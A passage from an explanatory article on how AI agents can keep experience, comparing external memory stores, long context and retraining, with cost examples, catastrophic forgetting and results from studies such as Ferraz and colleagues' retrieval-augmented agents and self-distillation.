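| Inspection | Easy, since entries are short texts | Possible but slow | Very difficult |
| Undoing an error | Edit or delete the entry | Delete the passage and whatever relied on it | Restore older weights or train again |

The last row matters most when the agent has learned something false, such as that clearing the cache fixes "connection refused". In a store, the developer can search for "cache" and delete the note, although other notes may repeat the claim. In a long history, the developer can also delete the passage, but later sessions in the same history may have acted on it. In the weights, there is no passage to delete, so the developer can either go back to a copy of the model saved before that training, which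 also discards everything the model has learned since, or train the model again and check that nothing else has changed.

### The cost of reading a million tokens

Suppose an agent's history is one million tokens long. The agent's task takes 40 steps, and the model reads its context at every step. The provider charges $2 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for text it has just processed and cached. These prices are invented, and the table leaves out the current task's own text.

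| | Whole history | 4,000 retrieved tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First step | $2.00 | $0.008 |
| Each later step | $0.20 | $0.0008 |
| Whole task | $9.80 | $0.04 |

Retrieval is 250 times cheaper here, with or without caching. Without caching, it costs $0.32 per task instead of $80. The gap in computation can be even larger, because a standard model compares each token with every earlier one. That takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million tokens and 8 million for 4,000 tokens.

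If a $500 training run made the history unnecessary, it would pay for itself after about 51 tasks compared with reading the whole history each time, but only after almost 13,000 tasks compared with retrieval. A developer whose project changes every month would have to pay for training again long before reaching 13,000 tasks.

However, retrieval saves money only if it finds the right memory. If a missed memory wastes an hour of a developer's time, worth $100, reading the whole history is cheaper once it prevents such a miss in about one task in ten.

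Retrieved text can also make up for most of the time it adds by reducing the number of steps a task takes. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* with a small model, Ministral 3-8B, on ALFWorld's household tasks. With two past trajectories in context, the model processed about 3,100 tokens per step instead of 490. But it needed an average of 30 steps per task instead of 48, so total running time rose by only 6%.

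Retrieving more trajectories doesn't always improve the results. As Ferraz and colleagues raised the number of retrieved trajectories from one to two to four, Ministral's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 39% to 51% to 64%. On difficult science tasks, with a store of trajectories from the same kinds of task, its success rate fell from 18% to 15% to 13%. The longer context may not be the only reason for the drop, because the extra trajectories were also less similar to the task. A version of another model with extra training on long texts made better use of additional trajectories, which suggests that long context will become more attractive as models get better at reading it.

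### How new training damages old abilities

Training a model on new material can ruin its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as learning new tasks at the expense of old ones. It happens because many pieces of knowledge depend on the same weights.

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

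y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The old fact is that the inputs (1, 1) should give 1, which they do with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The new fact is that (1, 0) should also give 1, but the model gives 0.5. Since the second input is 0, training on the new fact changes only w₁, which rises to 1. The model now gives the correct output of 1 for (1, 0), but it gives 1.5 for (1, 1).

The weights 1 and 0 would fit both facts. Training on the new fact alone can't find them, because it never changes w₂. If training alternates between the facts and fully corrects each in turn, the error on the old fact falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125, and so on. The standard remedy is to mix old examples with new ones, which is called replay.

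Training a real model on new facts can severely damage its existing abilities. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, the score still fell by 71%. Replay would help, but Lin and colleagues point out that the amount of old material to rehearse keeps growing. Current models also go through many stages of training, which makes it hard to choose a sample that protects all their abilities.

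An external store avoids this kind of damage. Adding a note about Redis leaves the note about refunds unchanged and only makes both a little harder to find.

### A fast store and a slow learner

Complementary learning systems theory explains how the brain might avoid catastrophic interference. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued that the brain needs one system to store individual events quickly and another to learn slowly what many events have in common, because no single system can do both well. The hippocampus does the first, keeping events apart, and the neocortex does the second. If the neocortex learned each event at full speed, it would damage older knowledge, as in the model with two weights. The hippocampus therefore replays stored events over time, partly during sleep, so the neocortex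 can learn them mixed in with others.

According to the theory, the slow learner depends on a store that can replay old events, and the store depends on the slow learner to turn separate events into general knowledge. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in *What Learning Systems Do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). In their version, the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge, and the hippocampus can support some generalisation by recalling several related events together.

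The first half of the argument applies well to AI agents. A developer who wants to retrain a model without damaging it needs old examples to mix with new ones, so it makes sense to keep the agent's records. Related methods can work without stored examples. UC San Diego's *Sleep derived how artificial neural networks can avoid catastrophic forgetting* (2022) describes neural networks that recovered forgotten tasks during a sleep-like phase, in which they trained offline on noisy input.

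The second half is less convincing, because a language model has already done most of its slow learning before an agent's first task. It can also read several transcripts and write down a general rule without any change to its weights, and a disk doesn't need emptying as a small biological store might. The theory therefore gives developers who retrain a good reason to keep a store, but little reason to start retraining if they already have one. Experiments are needed to show whether retraining adds anything.

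### Training a model to use its memory

Ferraz and colleagues ran such an experiment in March 2026 and measured the gains from retrieval and training separately. They divided ALFWorld's six kinds of task into three easy kinds, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and three hard kinds, such as heating an object first. They used LoRA to train four small models on successful trajectories from the easy kinds, then tested them on the hard kinds. A model with retrieval could read two trajectories from a store of 1,805 attempts at hard tasks. A scripted expert program, not the model, had made these attempts.

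The table shows the percentage of hard tasks the models completed successfully. In the last column, the models also had two retrieved trajectories in context during training, so that they could learn to use them.

| Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Retrieval added after training | Training with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
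| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

On unfamiliar kinds of task, retrieval alone gave the models access to what they hadn't practised, and it beat training alone with every model. Training alone was better on the easy kinds, which the models had trained on. Ministral, for example, succeeded on 98.6% of easy tasks after training and 54.8% with retrieval.

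Training with retrieval gave the best results. On ALFWorld, the gain was largest for Gemma, which could hardly use the retrieved trajectories at first and didn't learn to through ordinary training. On ScienceWorld's hard tasks, the four models averaged about 12% with retrieval only, 11% with training only, 18% with retrieval added after training and 27% when trained with retrieval, though Gemma gained nothing on these tasks. The ALFWorld test had only 61 hard tasks, so each one is worth 1.6 points, but most of the differences on ALFWorld are far larger.

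This combination differs from the one in the theory of complementary learning systems, where the slow learner gradually takes over the content of the store. In these experiments, the details of the hard tasks stayed in the store, and training taught the model how to read them. When Ferraz and colleagues repeated the test on Ministral with an empty store, the model trained with retrieval succeeded on 30.6% of hard tasks, about the same as the model with ordinary training (31.1%). The model trained with retrieval succeeded on 83.6% with only 15 relevant trajectories, five for each hard kind, but on only 41.5% with 1,748 trajectories from the easy kinds. With the full store, it succeeded on 91.8%.

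Several other systems change the store while training the model. *TalentRL* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that revise written skills and leave the model unchanged. In *SkillRL* (2026), a stronger model first demonstrates how to find and apply skills from a library. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning with retrieved skills in its context, and the system adds new skills as the agent encounters new difficulties. *SkillForge* (2026) explains that each skill consists of a name, a principle and a condition for using it, and that the agent earns a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt.

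The library slows training somewhat. In timings from *Skill1* (2026), a training step with SkillRL took 22% longer than one without a library at the first checkpoint and 10% longer at the last, although the library had grown from 60 skills to 83. *Skill1* also trains the model to choose and write skills. Without that training, the agent relied on a few popular skills and ignored most of the others. In systems like these, it is hard to tell how much of the agent's performance comes from its library and how much from its new weights, so the separate columns in the ALFWorld results are useful.

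### Writing experience into the weights

A developer who wants the knowledge in the weights first has to decide what to train on, and the raw record works badly. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The model answered 9% of questions fully correctly after further training on the articles themselves, and 80% after training on questions and answers about them.

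Their own method, self-distillation, lets a model learn from what it could do with help. It uses one model in two roles:

1. As the student, the model sees only a question and writes an answer.
2. As the teacher, the model sees the same question along with an expert's answer or the relevant text. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

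The reward for each token is in effect:

reward = log (probability with help / probability without help)

If the model gives "Redis" a probability of 0.1 as the next word without help and 0.9 with it, the reward is log 9 ≈ 2.2. Every token gets such a signal, while a pass-or-fail reward gives one signal for the whole attempt. Because the model trains on its own answers, its weights also tend to change less, and it forgets less.

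Self-distillation brought the score on the disaster questions to 89%. The model with retrieval scored 91%, but it always received the right article. Without the article it could answer none of the questions, so a real search would have to find the right one about 98% of the time to match self-distillation (0.89 / 0.91 ≈ 0.98). On questions that depended on the new facts indirectly, the self-distilled model scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary training and 100% for retrieval with the right article. The articles didn't fit in the model's context window, so long context wasn't an option.

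When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills one after another, ordinary training lost each skill as the next one began, while self-distillation kept all three. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times the computation and took four times as long as ordinary training. Its success depends on how well the model learns from text in its context. It did worse than ordinary training with a 3-billion-parameter model but scored seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. The experiments used expert demonstrations, so they don't show whether an agent could learn this way from its own untidy transcripts.

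Another way to limit forgetting is to change fewer weights. Lin and colleagues built a model in which one layer is a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up a few matching slots and combines their contents, much as Neural Episodic Control does with stored values. To teach the model a new fact, their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, trains only 500 slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and seldom for ordinary text. The model's score on general questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% and 71% for the other methods, and it learned the new facts at least as well. Training every slot used for the fact caused much more forgetting, because some of those slots are also needed for general purposes such as grammar.

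In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added such a table to an existing model with half a billion weights, using consumer hardware, and also found little forgetting. Developers may therefore be able to use the method without training a model from scratch. Both models are very small by current standards, and neither study involved an agent learning from its own attempts.

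### Google's sleep phase

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27, 2026, presents a method that alternates between taking in new material and a sleep phase without any. The details are in the paper by Behrouz and colleagues. Some parts of their model change often and others seldom. Before new material overwrites a fast-changing part, the program moves its knowledge to a slower one:

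1. It calculates the next update to the fast part but doesn't apply it.
2. It adds a few new weights to the slow part. It trains only these, so that the model with the update behaves like the model before it.
3. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast part.

In the model with two weights, this would be like adding a third weight for the new fact. Next, in a stage Google calls dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material. The program trains separate copies of the model on selected texts and rewards the model for the texts that improve a copy's results. Anthropic's dreaming, by contrast, edits notes and does not change the weights.

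The practice texts come from an earlier method, SEAL. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL as a way for a model to write its own training data and work out how best to learn from it. Behrouz and colleagues tested both methods on questions about short passages that the model had studied but could no longer see. The model answered 31.9% correctly before studying, 33.4% after plain training on a passage, 46.7% with SEAL and 48.9% with the full sleep method. Without dreaming, the sleep method reached 35.7%, so most of the gain came from the practice texts. They didn't test a system that could look up the passage, which would probably have done much better.

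The evidence on forgetting is more encouraging. When a model studied two unfamiliar languages one after the other using only its context, it lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, it translated almost as well as when it had studied each language alone. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as close to zero loss over several stages of learning. However, two languages are too few to show what happens after months of use.

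### Can retrieval create new skills?

People who favour retraining sometimes argue that retrieval can remind a model of facts but can't give it new skills. A counterexample would be a model with fixed weights that can't do a certain kind of task without retrieved memory, however often it tries, but can do new tasks of that kind with it, even though copying a stored answer wouldn't solve them.

The untrained Ministral model comes close to meeting all four. On ALFWorld's hard tasks, it succeeded 0% of the time without retrieval and 65% with four retrieved trajectories. The rooms and objects differed from those in the stored attempts, so it had to adapt what it read. When given trajectories from easy tasks only, it rose to 63% on easy tasks but only 7% on hard ones, so the 65% reflects more than learning how to phrase commands. Ferraz and colleagues didn't let the model try each task hundreds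 of times without memory, so it may have had some small chance of success, but for practical purposes it gained an ability it had lacked.

However, that ability came from an expert's trajectories. There is much weaker evidence that an agent can create a skill when the store contains only its own attempts. When Ministral read failed attempts at the hard tasks, all made without memory, its success rate stayed at 0%. The version trained with retrieval improved from 31% to 61% when it read failed attempts, but it had new weights and could already do some of the tasks. The failed attempts may also have helped mainly by showing where objects were. On ScienceWorld, the same kind of memory made almost no difference to the trained version (3.1% without and 4.7% with).

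Another test is to give the agent without memory repeated attempts at each task. In the *MemRL* experiments, the agent solved slightly more tasks in ten rounds with memory than in ten independent attempts without it. Without memory, the agent might have been unable to solve some of the extra tasks, or it might only have needed more attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on a trained model, which kept its lead even when each model had 128 attempts, so the training had done more than make existing successes more frequent. To show the same for retrieval convincingly, an experiment would need to run this stricter test with a memory store that began empty.

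However, some evidence suggests that weights can hold skills a model can't pick up from its context. Behrouz and colleagues tested a model with one billion weights on coloured-grid puzzles from ARC. With a few examples in context, it solved none of the test puzzles. After it trained on practice material made from those examples, its success rate was 80%. The test had only eight puzzles, and Behrouz and colleagues had excluded those that were unsolvable under standard set-ups. A model this small also learns poorly from examples in context, so a larger one might not need the training. The retraining result in Continual-ARC also supports the idea, since training, unlike notes, reduced spending on unfamiliar rules.

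An agent could still extend its abilities by building on its own results. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a session allows only 30. An agent without memory would never finish, but one that saves a tested script at the end of each session could finish in the fourth, without any change to its weights. The agent can now do a job it couldn't do before, though whether this counts as a new skill or only as a longer session is partly a matter of definition.
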